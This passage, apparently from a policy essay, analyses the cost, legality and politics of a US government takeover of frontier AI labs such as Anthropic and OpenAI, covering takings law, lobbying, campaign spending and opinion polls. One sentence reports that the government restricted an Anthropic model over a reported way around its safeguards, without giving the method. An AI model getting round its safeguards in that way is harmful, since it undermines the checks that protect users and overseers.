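| Initial net cost if it loses a quarter | $440 billion | $540 billion |
| Initial net cost if it loses half | $880 billion | $1.09 trillion |

At an interest rate of 4.1 percent, borrowing to make the purchase would raise the federal interest bill by 7 to 9 percent. The added interest would be about twice what Anthropic now spends on compute.

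The net cost would start at zero, because the Treasury would owe $1.75 trillion and own a company worth the same amount. If Anthropic paid no dividends and the Treasury borrowed to cover the interest, the company would have to be worth $2.14 trillion after five years for the government to break even. Private investors who paid the same price presumably hoped it would be worth more than that.

Two other items would offset part of the price. Pejic puts the money Anthropic raised from its stock market debut and a private placement at $107 billion, and the government would own whatever was left of it. The government would also recover some of the payment as capital gains tax, because founders, employees and early backers got their shares cheaply. However, tax law lets owners of condemned property defer that tax if they buy similar property.

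Borrowing for a purchase also puts less strain on the economy than borrowing the same amount to build data centers, because construction uses up steel, chips and labor, while a purchase exchanges one financial asset for another. The former shareholders would have $1.75 trillion to reinvest, perhaps partly in Treasury bonds. After the Second World War, Britain's Labour government paid the owners of nationalized industries largely in government bonds rather than cash.

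### What the government would own after people left

Most of Anthropic's price reflects expected growth. By Pejic's figures, its third-quarter revenue was $17 billion, so the first-day price was about 26 times a year's revenue at that rate. The expected growth depends on researchers who can resign and customers who can switch to a rival.

jhallard, in *Can You Nationalize a Frontier AI Lab?*, imagines how a lab might decline under government pressure. jhallard worked for several years on the technical side of one. In this scenario, the defense department first forces the lab to remove safeguards from a model.

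1. The staff comply, but they work fewer late nights and spend more time on paperwork that protects them from blame.
2. Three or four senior researchers leave within a month. The lab has to reorganize their teams, which slows down everyone else.
3. Investors start to worry about political risk. The lab struggles to raise money for computing power that it has already agreed to buy.
4. The government guarantees its debts and asks for board seats and more classified work in return. Security clearances divide the staff.
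5. Employees who came for the money leave as their shares lose value, and business customers follow. The government now controls a lab that has fallen behind its rivals.

This is a thought experiment about a lab that resists, and jhallard says the details are invented. There is better evidence that a team would be hard to replace. Meta hired leading researchers from OpenAI and DeepMind with pay packages worth tens of millions of dollars, but jhallard, writing in 2026, did not think Meta had caught up with the top American labs. The number of people who would leave a government lab is much less certain.

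A purchase at full price could make departures more likely than in jhallard's story, because it would pay employees for their shares. Many would become rich and lose their main financial reason to stay. If the lab became an ordinary federal agency, most salaries also could not exceed about $200,000 unless Congress made an exception. But some researchers might stay out of patriotism or for access to the largest computers, and they would have fewer places to go if the government took over every leading American lab at once.

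The rule in *Virginia Electric*, which protects owners from an unfair price, would put much of this risk on the Treasury. Suppose Congress passes a takeover law when Anthropic's shares trade at $120, and so many researchers quit before the transfer that the business is worth only $80 a share. The government would still owe about $120 a share, which is $40 a share, or $720 billion in total, more than the company would then be worth.

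### The losses that come with OpenAI

A buyer of OpenAI would also have to cover its losses. OpenAI's revenue reached $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026, nearly 50 percent more than in the second, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI Q3 revenue soars nearly 50% to US$10 billion* (2026). Its operating loss still grew, from $10.1 billion to $10.9 billion, according to Landymore's *OpenAI Is Sustaining Enormous Losses* (2026). It lost $1.09 for every dollar of revenue, down from about $1.50 in the second quarter.

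The $10.9 billion is an adjusted loss that excludes $2.6 billion of share-based pay, according to *OpenAI季度营收暴增近50%至百亿美元，但亏损仍在扩大* (2026), from the Chinese financial site 金融界. With that pay included, the loss was $13.5 billion. Share-based pay uses no cash while OpenAI is private, but a lab owned entirely by the government would have no shares to give out. It would need more than $10 billion a year in cash to keep pay at the same level.

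OpenAI would not need rescuing immediately. Forlini reports that the company expects to use up $45 billion of cash in 2026 and has $130 billion on its balance sheet. If all of that is available to spend, it would last almost three years at the same rate. But the outlook depends on sales, and annualized revenue was about $50 billion at the end of November, unchanged from two months earlier and about 20 percent below the company's target.

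Investors already expect these losses and value OpenAI lower because of them, so adding all of them to the purchase price would overstate the cost. But Congress might still have to provide the cash to cover the losses as they occurred.

Anthropic would be much less of a burden. Pejic puts OpenAI's third-quarter operating loss at 24 times Anthropic's, which implies a loss of around half a billion dollars for Anthropic. Anthropic reported a loss of $104 billion for the first nine months of the year, but much of that was a one-off charge, according to Stan (2026), in *Anthropic shares close 17% above IPO price*.

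### Paying for less than the whole company

The government could take over a lab without buying all of it. Just over half of Anthropic's shares would cost between $0.9 trillion and $1.1 trillion, which would be enough for a formal takeover if every share carried one vote. But owning most of a company's shares does not always bring control of it. Elon Musk has long held most of the votes at SpaceX with a minority of its shares, and Anthropic set up a trust in 2023 with the right to choose some of its directors. A takeover law would have to deal with such arrangements.

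If the government's directors turned away paying customers so that the Pentagon could use the chips, the remaining shareholders might sue them for neglecting the company's interests. The shareholders might also argue that the government had in effect taken their shares. If a court agreed, the total cost could approach the full price of the company.

Buying only the unit that develops models would cost far less than buying all of SpaceX or Alphabet, which mostly do other business, but it would save little at Anthropic, which has few other businesses and mostly rents its computers. The government might try to buy Anthropic's models and equipment piece by piece, because compensation based on market value often excludes losses such as goodwill and future profits, as a law review note on *United States v. Fuller* explains. The owners would reply that the government had destroyed a working company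 and should pay what the whole company was worth.

Congress could also give a federal administrator the power to run a lab for a few years while investors kept their shares. The government would then owe something closer to rent. The U.S. Supreme Court dealt with a small version of this problem in *United States v. General Motors* (1945), after the government temporarily took over warehouse space that General Motors was leasing. The government's expert valued the space at 35 cents per square foot a year, and the company's experts at 43 cents. The company also wanted the cost of moving out. The Court held that compensation should be based on the rent for a short occupancy, and that moving costs could help establish that rent.

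Temporary control can have lasting costs. In 1949 the Court ruled that the government owed a laundry in Omaha for the customers it lost while the Army occupied its plant. Two years later the Court made the government cover some of the operating losses of a coal mine seized during the war. If the government returned a lab to its owners after three years, and the lab had lost its researchers and customers in that time, the owners would have a much larger claim of the same kind.

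The cheapest option is for the government to copy a model and let the lab keep the original. Compensation depends on the owner's loss, not the government's gain, so the government might pay little if the copy stayed on a secret military network and a lot if it leaked. But copying a model would not give the government control of the company, and jhallard expects the copy to fall behind the best private models within a quarter. The government would pay no purchase price for shares that a company gave it or handed over as a tax.

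### How much of the objection is about money

The obstacle to buying one lab is mainly legal and political. The Treasury could afford the interest of $72 billion to $89 billion a year, which is 4 or 5 percent of discretionary spending, and customers already cover most of Anthropic's operating costs. But the president would need authority from Congress to take over a lab. In 1952 the Supreme Court stopped President Truman from seizing the country's steel mills without that authority.

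Congress might not have to appropriate the money in advance. If a law authorized the taking but provided no money, the owners could sue for compensation, and the Judgment Fund, a permanent appropriation created in 1956, could pay what the court awarded. That weakens the critics' premise that all the money would need a new vote, although few members of Congress would vote for such a law without asking what it would cost.

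Federal budgets normally record a purchase of shares as spending, with no credit for the shares' value, so buying Anthropic would roughly double the reported annual deficit. Congress can change this, and in 2008 it had the budget record the bank rescue's purchases at their estimated net cost. Congress also limits the total federal debt. It set the limit at $41.1 trillion in July 2025, and the debt has since reached $40 trillion, so the Treasury could not borrow enough to buy Anthropic unless Congress raised the limit.

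Cost matters much more if the government wants to buy all the leading labs. Borrowing $5.4 trillion to buy Anthropic, OpenAI and SpaceX at 4.1 percent interest would add about $220 billion a year to the government's interest payments, raising them by a fifth. DeepMind would still belong to Alphabet. Lenders might also demand higher rates. Federal debt held by the public is larger than the economy, so an increase of a tenth of a percentage point would eventually add more than $30 billion a year. The merger of leading labs that Aschenbrenner describes would face these costs if the government bought out their owners.

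## The technology industry's political influence

A president who wanted to take over an AI lab would need authority from Congress, so the technology industry would have many chances to stop the plan. It could use campaign money, lobbyists and sympathetic officials. It also has structural power, because the government depends on its investment. Technology companies have fought over AI regulation since 2025 with mixed results, but they have never fought a formal takeover, so the evidence for this objection is indirect.

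### Lindblom and Culpepper on business power

Charles Lindblom, an American political scientist, gave the best-known account of structural power in *Politics and Markets* (1977). He argued that business managers in a market economy decide how much to invest and how many people to employ, yet voters blame elected officials when jobs disappear. Officials can forbid a company to do something, but they can't order it to invest. They therefore have to offer inducements such as lower taxes or lighter regulation, and they listen to business more closely than to any other interest group.

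In *The Market as Prison* (1982), Lindblom added that companies punish unwelcome policies without intending to. If a new law makes factories less profitable, managers build fewer of them and unemployment rises. Officials who expect this may drop a policy before they propose it.

Lindblom's argument applies better to regulation than to a takeover, because a government that owned a lab could decide the lab's investment itself. But the government would still depend on private investment in the rest of the economy, and investors who had seen it take over Anthropic might put less money into other AI companies, or into any industry they thought it could take over next.

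Companies still lose many political fights, and Pepper Culpepper argued in *Quiet Politics and Business Power* (2011) that the outcome depends partly on public attention. He studied how France, Germany, Japan and the Netherlands set rules for hostile takeovers, in which a buyer acquires a company against its managers' wishes. The rules affected many jobs, but few voters followed the subject. Politicians largely left it to organized managers, who had expertise and lobbyists and usually got the rules they wanted. These advantages counted for less on executive pay, which voters do notice.

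A takeover of OpenAI would get heavy press coverage, so by Culpepper's reasoning the labs would lose much of their usual advantage in the main vote. They would keep that advantage when committees debate details that few voters follow, such as the date on which a tribunal should value Anthropic's shares. The choice of date could change the price by hundreds of billions of dollars.

### Campaign money in the 2026 midterms

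AI companies, executives and investors gave more than $180 million to super PACs and similar groups before the November 2026 midterms, according to Campaign Legal Center's *The AI Industry's Influence Operation* (2026). Super PACs are political committees that can spend unlimited sums on elections if they do not coordinate with candidates. The donors were copying the cryptocurrency industry, whose super PAC, Fairshake, had spent heavily in 2024 to defeat the industry's critics and support its allies.

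But the AI donors disagree about regulation. Leading the Future, which launched in August 2025, wants light regulation and one national set of rules that overrides state laws. The venture capitalists Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz gave it $25 million each, and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and his wife Anna are also among its biggest donors. Public First, a rival network with significant backing from Anthropic, wants stronger safeguards. AI super PACs spent $79 million on 68 House and Senate seats, according to *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* (Stan, 2026).

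Their biggest fight was the June Democratic primary for a House seat in New York City. Leading the Future spent more than $8.1 million against Alex Bores, a state legislator who had co-written New York's AI safety law, and Public First spent about $15 million to support him. Bores lost, but the winner, Micah Lasher, had also campaigned on AI safety.

The two networks spent more than two-fifths of their primary money on that contest, according to figures in *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (Sledge, 2026). They then became cautious. A few days before the general election, Sledge found that only 5 percent of their direct spending had gone to contested general-election races. Their largest outlay on such a race was $4.8 million, which groups linked to Leading the Future spent in support of Darline Graham, a Republican Senate candidate in South Carolina. She lost to a Democrat who had called her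 "Data Center Darline". Sam Altman had said in October that AI money in politics was clearly not working.

Super PACs can report high success rates by backing candidates who would have won anyway. White's *How crypto and AI lost the midterms* (2026) calculates that Fairshake's side won all 74 races in which its candidate was the favorite but only 10 of 18 competitive ones. White's *Election results* reports that crypto and AI money together achieved its goal in 80 of 88 primaries. The general election went much worse. White's *Crypto and AI's $250 million election goes sideways* (2026) lists twelve competitive races with early results, and the super PACs' side lost nine of them. Crypto companies supplied about two-thirds of the $250 million, so these combined figures are only a rough guide to the AI networks.

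The losses do not prove that voters were reacting against AI. *How AI Backlash Shaped the 2026 Midterms* (Chow, 2026) gives weight to anger over data centers, but *Takeaways from the 2026 midterm elections* (Zimmermann, 2026) reads the results as a rejection of President Trump's agenda after the Iran war and rising costs. A Republican funded by the AI industry could have lost for those reasons alone.

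Members of Congress now have less reason to fear an AI super PAC. Early in the year, Sludge (2026) reported that Leading the Future was advertising $125 million in campaign funds, but the super PAC ended the campaign with just over $20 million. Its donors could easily replace the money, and would have good reason to if Congress took up a bill to take over AI companies, but a threat to spend millions against the bill's supporters would be less intimidating than it was before November.

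### Lobbyists and officials from the industry

Lobbying costs these companies very little. Issue One, a group that campaigns against the influence of money in politics, reports in *Armies of Lobbyists Helped Big Tech Rack up Victories* that eight large technology companies spent $71 million on federal lobbying in 2025. Anthropic, which is not one of the eight, now spends that much on compute in about 16 hours. The table gives Issue One's figures for five of the eight companies and Anthropic's from Bloomberg Government's *Lobbying Spending Splurge Rockets Trump-Linked Firm to the Top*.

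| Company | Federal lobbying in 2025 | Change from 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Meta | $26.3 million | up 8% |
| Alphabet | $16.6 million | up 12% |
| Microsoft | $10.1 million | down 2% |
| Nvidia | $5.0 million | nearly eight times as much |
| Anthropic | $3.1 million | more than four times as much |
| OpenAI | $3.0 million | up about 70% |

The totals cover all the companies' lobbying, on issues from children's online safety to trade. They kept rising in 2026. In the first quarter, the six companies in the table employed 307 lobbyists, more than one for every two members of Congress (Fortune, 2026). POGO's *Boom in Major AI Company Spending on Lobbyists* reports that OpenAI, Anthropic and Nvidia together spent about $7.5 million in the third quarter, 61 percent more than a year earlier. Meta alone spent $5.9 million in the same quarter (Gold, 2026, *Meta tops Big Tech lobbying as AI labs talk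 antitrust*).

OpenAI and Anthropic, the two labs with the most to lose from a government takeover, have much smaller lobbying operations than Meta and Alphabet. If they faced a takeover, both could afford to spend many times more on lobbying, but they could not as quickly gain the contacts that larger companies have built over decades.

Some officials also come from the industry. David Sacks, a venture capitalist, became Trump's chief adviser on AI and crypto. He sold holdings in companies such as Amazon, Meta and xAI, but Issue One found that he and his firm still controlled more than 400 investments in AI-related companies. Sriram Krishnan, a White House adviser on AI, came from Andreessen and Horowitz's firm. In June 2025 the Army Reserve commissioned executives from Meta, OpenAI and the defense software company Palantir as lieutenant colonels.

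Officials like Sacks can stop a proposal inside the White House before Congress hears of it. NOTUS's *Trump’s Plan to Meet With AI Companies Was News to AI Companies* reports that Sacks publicly attacked government ownership of AI after leaving his post, warning that it could end in a Chinese-style social credit system. But officials who come from the technology industry are not necessarily loyal to any particular lab. Emil Michael, a former Uber executive, for example, represented the Pentagon in its dispute with Anthropic.

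### How much the economy depends on AI

In 2025 many commentators said that data centers were supporting the American economy. Chen's *The Big AI State* cites the economist Jason Furman's calculation that without investment in data centers and information technology, the economy would have grown at an annual rate of 0.1 percent in the first half of that year.

In November 2025, as Chen notes, Trump wrote that investment in AI was helping to make the American economy the "HOTTEST" in the world. Because he has boasted about the boom, he has a reason to avoid anything that might end it.

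Furman's calculation covers only six months, however, and leaves out other spending that might have replaced spending on data centers. A takeover also would not have to stop data center construction, since a federally owned lab would still need the centers.

The stock market may give the industry more protection. At the end of 2025 seven technology companies, including Nvidia, Microsoft and Alphabet, made up about a third of the S&P 500, the main index of large American companies. If investors' fear of a takeover reduced the value of these seven by a fifth, the index would fall by almost 7 percent even if no other share moved. Trump has shown that he pays attention to markets. In April 2025 he suspended most of his new tariffs for 90 days after stock and bond prices fell sharply.

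Investors would probably worry less about the government buying one lab at full price than about later takeovers on worse terms. An administration could try to reassure investors by promising to stop at one lab, but the merger that Aschenbrenner forecasts would include all the leading labs.

The companies depend on the government too. Chen describes how the Trump administration has sped up data center construction by cutting back environmental reviews, leasing out federal land and offering financial help. The Cairo Review points out that labs also need official support for power supplies and foreign sales. An administration could withhold this help from a lab that resisted it. Lindblom argues that officials must persuade businesses to invest, but AI companies also have to persuade officials to grant them permits.

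### The fight over state AI laws

The industry's main goal in Congress has been preemption, a federal law that overrides state laws on AI. In May 2025 the House passed a ten-year moratorium on enforcing state AI laws as part of Trump's tax and spending bill. Minkin, also of Issue One, found that eight large technology companies spent $36 million on lobbying in the first half of that year, while Congress was considering the moratorium.

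State officials of both parties, child-safety groups and conservative populists objected to the moratorium. The Senate rewrote it as a condition for receiving federal broadband money, and Senator Marsha Blackburn, a Tennessee Republican, negotiated a five-year version. She then abandoned the compromise and proposed removing the whole provision. The Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove it on July 1, 2025. The margin overstates the opposition, because even Ted Cruz, the moratorium's leading supporter in the Senate, voted for removal once the moratorium was certain to lose.

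Republican leaders tried again later that year with the annual defense policy bill and failed. In December 2025 Trump signed an executive order that set up a task force to sue states over their AI laws. The president cannot repeal a state law by executive order, and the states can defend their laws in court, although Issue One calls the order a moratorium. EPIC, a privacy group, has contested every federal attempt at preemption since then, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026).

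The most serious attempt in 2026 to preempt state AI laws came from Representatives Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat. Their draft bill of June 4 would suspend state laws on AI development for three years (Roll Call, *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws*, 2026). It would also write existing federal AI programs into law (Kelley, *Lawmakers propose AI framework that would preempt state laws for 3 years*, 2026). In exchange for the suspension, OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI and Google DeepMind would have to accept audits twice a year. House Democrats rejected the draft within hours, according to Tech Times' *Federal AI Regulation Bill Freezes State Consumer Protections for Three Years* (2026).

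Addicting Info's *Who gets to regulate AI?* recounts that by late October Congress had passed no comprehensive AI law and the dispute had moved to the courts, with Colorado's law as the test case. The Democrats who rejected the June draft will control the House from January 2027, so supporters of preemption will need many more of their votes.

After a year and a half of trying, the industry has not obtained preemption, the law it wanted most, from a Congress that its allies controlled. That failure is limited evidence about whether the industry could stop a takeover, because blocking a bill takes fewer votes than passing one. Preemption needs a majority in both chambers and usually 60 votes in the Senate, while the companies would normally need only 41 senators to block a takeover bill.

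Congress has also passed no law requiring frontier labs to submit to federal audits or licensing, though members have introduced at least 99 bills related to AI, according to a count that POGO cites. The industry's influence may be part of the reason, but most bills on any subject fail, and the companies disagreed about how much regulation they wanted.

### Federal action without Congress

AI companies have less influence over the executive branch than their access to it would suggest. In late May 2026 the White House withdrew an executive order on frontier models, and on June 2 it issued a revised version, which made early government access to new models voluntary. The Cairo Review describes the episode as a sign of debate within the administration over how close the government should be to the labs. Successful lobbying could also explain the revision, but the two versions were similar,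 so if the companies did press for changes, they gained little beyond a short delay.

In June, Trump told reporters that he would soon meet AI companies to discuss government shareholdings. According to NOTUS, executives learned of the meeting from those remarks, and Anthropic had not yet discussed the idea with officials. NOTUS also suggests that the companies' need for federal support would make it hard for them to oppose him openly.

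The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces consumer protection law, opened an investigation the same summer. In October, CBS News said the FTC had subpoenaed Anthropic and OpenAI, reportedly for documents about safety incidents, safeguards and privacy policies. Later that month, Axios reported that the commission had demanded testimony from Anthropic's executives. Anthropic said the investigation could bring significant costs and force it to change how it designs its models. The FTC didn't need a new law to do this, because it can already investigate unfair or deceptive business practices.

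An FTC investigation could lead to orders about how a lab tests its models or handles its users' data, though the commission can't use it to acquire the company. The industry's allies in Congress can do much less about this kind of soft nationalization than about a takeover bill.

The industry's unpopularity makes it safer for officials to act against AI companies, and they can expect some public approval for doing so. On the day of the midterms, voters rejected AI data centers in 40 of 41 ballot measures. However, people who do not want a data center near their homes may object just as much if the federal government owns it.

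### Whether the companies could stop a takeover

If the fight took place in Congress, the companies would start with a large advantage. A takeover's supporters might try to use reconciliation to avoid the 60-vote threshold, but Senate rules exclude provisions whose effect on the budget is merely incidental to their purpose. These rules might allow the money for a takeover but exclude the legal power to run a lab. The Senate tied the 2025 moratorium to broadband money partly because of the same restriction.

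This supports the critics' conclusion in ordinary times, but any well-organized opponent of a bill has the same advantage. To block a bill, the companies would still have to persuade 41 senators to side with them against a president who said that national security was at stake.

Technology companies would also have to act together, and they have fought one another for two years. In the year's most expensive AI primary, Public First, which favors regulation, spent almost twice as much as its rival Leading the Future, although an alliance executive told POGO that "all of the money" was against regulation and accountability. The government temporarily restricted Anthropic's Fable 5 model because of a reported way around its safeguards, and public reporting suggests that Amazon Web Services had alerted officials to the problem. Amazon invests in Anthropic and is one of its main suppliers of computing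 power.

A takeover of one lab could help its rivals, which might hire its researchers and win its customers. Taking over all the leading labs at once would give them a shared reason to resist, but their suppliers might still hesitate to join them, because Nvidia could sell chips to a federal lab and Amazon and Microsoft could rent computers to it. Alphabet has a stronger reason to resist, because the government would have to separate DeepMind from the rest of Google.

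Compensation would divide the opposition further. An investor who received the full market price would lose mainly the chance of future gains, which weakens the objection's premise that owners stand to lose a great deal. Some investors in a lab with falling sales might be glad to sell. Executives would lose their positions and their say over the technology, and payment for their shares would not replace either, so they might fight harder than shareholders.

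A company may also use its influence to get the government involved in its business. In November 2025 OpenAI's finance chief, Sarah Friar, suggested that the federal government could guarantee loans for AI chips. She withdrew the suggestion within hours, and Sacks wrote that there would be no federal bailout for AI. Altman has offered officials shares in OpenAI. If a lab ran short of money, its lobbyists might ask for loan guarantees, and Congress might want board seats in return. A few such bargains could give the government much of the control that Aschenbrenner predicts, partly as a result of the industry's own lobbying.

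The objection from political power is therefore strongest against the forecast that Congress will take over several healthy labs against their will. It is much weaker against the forecast that the government will take over a single lab with powerful rivals, and it gives no reason to doubt that the government will gain control through deals the companies want.

### What would show that influence had stopped a takeover

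If the government never takes over an AI lab, critics may say that the industry prevented it, but the reason could also be that no president ever wanted to. Matthew Crenson faced a similar problem in *The Un-Politics of Air Pollution* (1971), a study of why some American cities were slow to control smoke. East Chicago, a steel town in Indiana, passed a clean air law in 1949, but neighboring Gary did not pass one until 1962. Gary depended on one company, U.S. Steel, and Crenson argued that the city's leaders held back because they expected the company to object, even though it stayed largely silent. Comparing Gary with East Chicago allowed him to explain the delay.

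The American AI industry has no such counterpart, so the evidence would have to come from an actual attempt to nationalize it. The clearest evidence would be an administration that drafted a takeover bill, had the votes to fund it, and dropped it after the labs lobbied against it. Memos or testimony in which officials said they dropped the bill because of the companies' opposition would strengthen that evidence. If officials cited the cost instead, the objection from private capital would explain the outcome better.

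Lobbying records would help only a little. Companies must report every quarter which bills they lobbied on, but not which side they took or how much they spent on each. Researchers would also need to know what officials had considered and rejected in private, because Lindblom's theory predicts that the most effective influence keeps bills from being proposed, which leaves companies nothing to lobby against.

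The public proposals so far have not tested how well AI labs could resist nationalization. Blackburn, who led the vote against the moratorium, has drafted a bill that mentions "potential nationalization or other strategic measures" for superintelligence, which The Cairo Review interprets as early contingency planning. The president does not support Sanders's plan for 50 percent public ownership, and the administration has not asked Congress for power to run a lab. Aschenbrenner expects officials to want that power only after AI has alarmed them, so the absence of a serious attempt by December 2026 is weak evidence of the labs' ability to resist one.

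## American attitudes to state ownership

The cultural objection, that Americans are too hostile to state ownership to accept a takeover, combines three claims.

1. Most voters dislike government ownership of companies and would punish a politician who took over an AI lab.
2. Most elected officials share the dislike, or fear voters who do, so hardly any of them will propose a takeover.
3. Earlier generations built the same dislike into laws and institutions, which would obstruct a takeover even if opinion changed.

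Polls from 2025 and 2026 support the claim about voters for companies in general, but not for shares in AI companies. The claim about officials was more accurate in 2009 than it is now. Legal obstacles exist, but Congress could remove many of them with an ordinary law.

### Louis Hartz and the liberal tradition

The best-known scholarly explanation of American hostility to state ownership comes from *The Liberal Tradition in America* (1955), by the Harvard political scientist Louis Hartz. Hartz used "liberalism" to mean the ideas of the English philosopher John Locke, who held that people own what they earn and that governments exist to protect their rights and property.

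1. In feudal Europe, birth largely fixed a person's rank.
2. The European middle class had to fight the aristocracy for equal rights. Workers learned from that fight to think of society as a set of classes, and socialist parties grew out of this way of thinking.
3. The settlers of America left the feudal order behind, so they never had to overthrow it.
4. Socialism therefore found little support in America, and nearly everyone took Locke's ideas for granted, including people who had never heard of him.

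If Hartz is right, most Americans hardly regard state ownership as an option to weigh against private ownership. Critics of the takeover forecast need a claim this strong, because a national security scare might override a mild preference for private business.

But Hartz also knew that American governments had often owned businesses. In an earlier book, *Economic Policy and Democratic Thought* (1948), he described how Pennsylvania bought shares in banks, turnpikes and canal companies before the Civil War, and built its own canals and railroads. In the 1955 book he argued that Franklin Roosevelt's New Deal departed a long way from Locke without much philosophical resistance, because Roosevelt presented his programs as practical experiments and never attacked the creed. Hartz's theory therefore predicts that Americans will reject socialism as a doctrine, but it allows for state ownership that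 nobody defends on doctrinal grounds.

### The free-market case against public stakes

The objection took its current form in June 2026, when news spread that the Trump administration was discussing federal shareholdings in AI companies. Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute compared the idea to the Civil Aeronautics Board, the agency that once set airline routes and fares. Alfred Kahn, the economist President Carter appointed to reform the board, concluded that it protected the airlines so thoroughly that only abolishing it would help passengers. Thierer expects AI companies with a federal shareholder to compete for officials' favor in the same way and use it to keep out new rivals.

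*The Siren Song of AI Nationalization*, from NetChoice, a trade association of internet companies, calls public stakes "fundamentally un-American". Its most specific argument is that a government with billions of dollars in the leading labs would have a conflict of interest, since it would have a reason to protect them, perhaps by writing safety rules that only large companies can afford to follow. Even a small stake could be worth that much. Axios' *Trump the dealmaker wants a slice of the AI boom* (2026) puts the value of 2 percent of a $3 trillion company at $60 billion.

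Many conservatives oppose a central bank digital currency, a form of electronic money that they fear would let officials track and block purchases. David Sacks wrote that they should worry even more about an AI system under central government control (reported in Ma, 2026, *Former AI czar calls Sanders’ proposal for government equity a ‘stupidity tax’*). He predicted that officials would use such a system against conservatives, with worse results than the limits on social media posts during the pandemic.

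Much of this concern has little to do with who owns the shares. Thierer's example of political pressure on speech is Brendan Carr, the chairman of the Federal Communications Commission (FCC), who threatened broadcasters' licenses over their coverage of the Iran war. The FCC owns none of those broadcasters. If the example is persuasive, it is a reason to fear soft nationalization about as much as a formal takeover. Sacks's fear also depends partly on who is in office. Axios attributes his objection to his libertarian leanings and to what federal stakes could mean with Democrats in power.

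All three opposed an idea that a Republican president had taken up. The Competitive Enterprise Institute's *The Trump-Sanders plan to nationalize AI* complains that Trump, socialists and many AI companies now want much the same thing. If American culture already ruled out public stakes, free-market groups would not need to campaign against them.

### What the polls asked

Two polls from the summer of 2026 gave almost opposite results. In July, CNBC found that 19 percent of voters thought it appropriate for the federal government to own part of US-based companies and 49 percent did not, according to CNBC's summary in Opinion Today (2026). In Verasight's *June 2026 AI Survey* (2026), 69 percent of adults supported making AI companies give half their stock to a public fund.

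Two polls from August 2025, just after Trump announced a federal stake in the chipmaker Intel, also seem to conflict. The Washington Times (2025) reported a survey by Plymouth Union Public (PUP) Research in which 62 percent favored federal stakes in certain subsidized companies. A few days later, 56 percent of the voters in Napolitan News Service's *Survey of 1,000 Registered Voters* (2025) said a significant federal stake in a private company was not appropriate. But more of those voters favored the Intel deal than opposed it.

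Two other polls are relevant, though they did not ask about ownership. *Most Americans Say Tech Companies Should Be Allowed to Set AI Limits* (2026), from the technology policy think tank ITIF, reports a Morning Consult survey about the Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic. Fox News' *Move over Big Brother, voters see Big Tech as greater threat* reports that voters see large technology companies as a greater threat than the government.

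In the table, quotation marks show words from the questions themselves, and the last column leaves out people who gave no opinion.

| Poll | Sample | What it asked | Result | In favor, among those with an opinion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PUP Research, August 22, 2025 | 600 people, weighted to match midterm voters | Whether the government "should have a stake" in companies that matter to national security and receive taxpayer support | 62% in favor | 62% |
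| Napolitan News Service, August 25–26, 2025 | 1,000 registered voters | Whether they favored Intel giving the government "10% stock ownership" for about $9 billion in grants | 43% in favor, 38% opposed | 53% |
| The same poll | The same voters | Whether it is appropriate for the government to take "a significant ownership stake in a private company" | 23% yes, 56% no | 29% |
| Morning Consult, February 25, 2026 | 1,976 adults | Whether they supported using emergency laws to force AI companies to comply | 35% in favor, 45% opposed | 44% |
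| Fox News, June 12–15, 2026 | 1,002 registered voters | Whether Big Tech or big government is the greater threat to the country's future | 52% Big Tech, 47% big government | Not applicable |
| Verasight, June 18–19, 2026 | 849 adults | Whether they supported a bill to make AI companies "transfer 50% of their stock to a fund owned by the American public" | 69% in favor, 32% opposed | 69% |
| CNBC, July 2026 | Voters | Whether it is appropriate for the government to own part of US-based companies | 19% yes, 49% no | 28% |

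### Why the answers differ

Part of the gap between the CNBC and Verasight polls comes from their answer choices. Nearly a third of the voters CNBC polled were undecided, while Verasight reported only support and opposition. Excluding undecided voters raises CNBC's figure to 28 percent, still 41 points below Verasight's.

The owner named in the question probably matters more. CNBC and Napolitan asked about ownership by the federal government, while Verasight asked about a fund belonging to "the American public". The two might be nearly the same in law, because federal officials or their appointees would probably manage the fund, but a fund owned by the public sounds more like a gift to the respondent. Trump similarly says the public would become a partner of the AI companies, and OpenAI calls its own proposal a Public Wealth Fund.

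Verasight's question did not mention payments to households, although many respondents may have assumed them. In another survey that month, Verasight's *Americans want policymakers to focus on AI* (2026), respondents could choose any number of AI policies from a list. The most popular, chosen by 39.9 percent, was a tax that would fund a dividend. TNW's *Most Americans now say the public should own half* warns that redistribution tends to poll better in the abstract than in detail. It also says that Americans back "forcing" companies to hand over stock, a harsher word than the pollster's "require".

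The kind of company matters too. CNBC's question covered every business in the country, including the respondent's employer, and Americans view AI companies less favorably than some other businesses. In Verasight's June survey, 37 percent of adults said that AI companies do more harm than good, and 27 percent said the reverse. For banks, 20 percent said more harm and 38 percent said more good. A poll about transferring half the stock of banks would help show how much of the 69 percent comes from dislike of AI companies and how much from the appeal of a public fund.

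Voters also distinguish between the government taking a share of a company's profits and having a say in how it is run. When Napolitan asked what the government should do with its Intel shares, 43 percent of respondents wanted to sell them as quickly as possible, while 32 percent wanted to keep them to influence the company's direction. In ITIF's survey, 53 percent of adults said that AI companies should be free to restrict how their technology is used, for example by banning domestic surveillance, while 29 percent would require them to give the military full access.

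Yet Americans accept strong government control for the sake of safety. In Verasight's June survey, 81 percent wanted the government to be able to block the release of an AI system that poses a risk. When officials and companies disagree about safety, 49 percent would give the government the final say and 15 percent the companies. These answers suggest that voters object less to officials blocking an AI system than to officials using one. This counts against Aschenbrenner's forecast, because the government project he predicts would do both.

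### Parties and presidents

Support for federal stakes also depends on who proposes them. In the PUP survey, 83 percent of Republicans favored Trump's approach, although their party is associated with free markets, and 51 percent of Democrats opposed it. *Steel Yourselves*, by the consulting firm FGS Global, helps explain the Republican support. In September 2025, the firm surveyed a panel of Americans who follow the news closely, so its figures do not describe the whole country. Only 8 percent of the Republicans worried about a shift toward socialism. Most said they trusted the president's willingness to take unusual steps, and many cited competition with China.

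Verasight told half of its respondents that Senator Bernie Sanders sponsored the stock transfer. Overall support was 64 percent in that group and 69 percent in the other, a difference that could be chance with about 850 people in each half. The difference was larger among Republicans, with 48 percent in support when Sanders was named and 59 percent when he was not, according to Verasight's *What do Americans from both parties agree on?* (2026).

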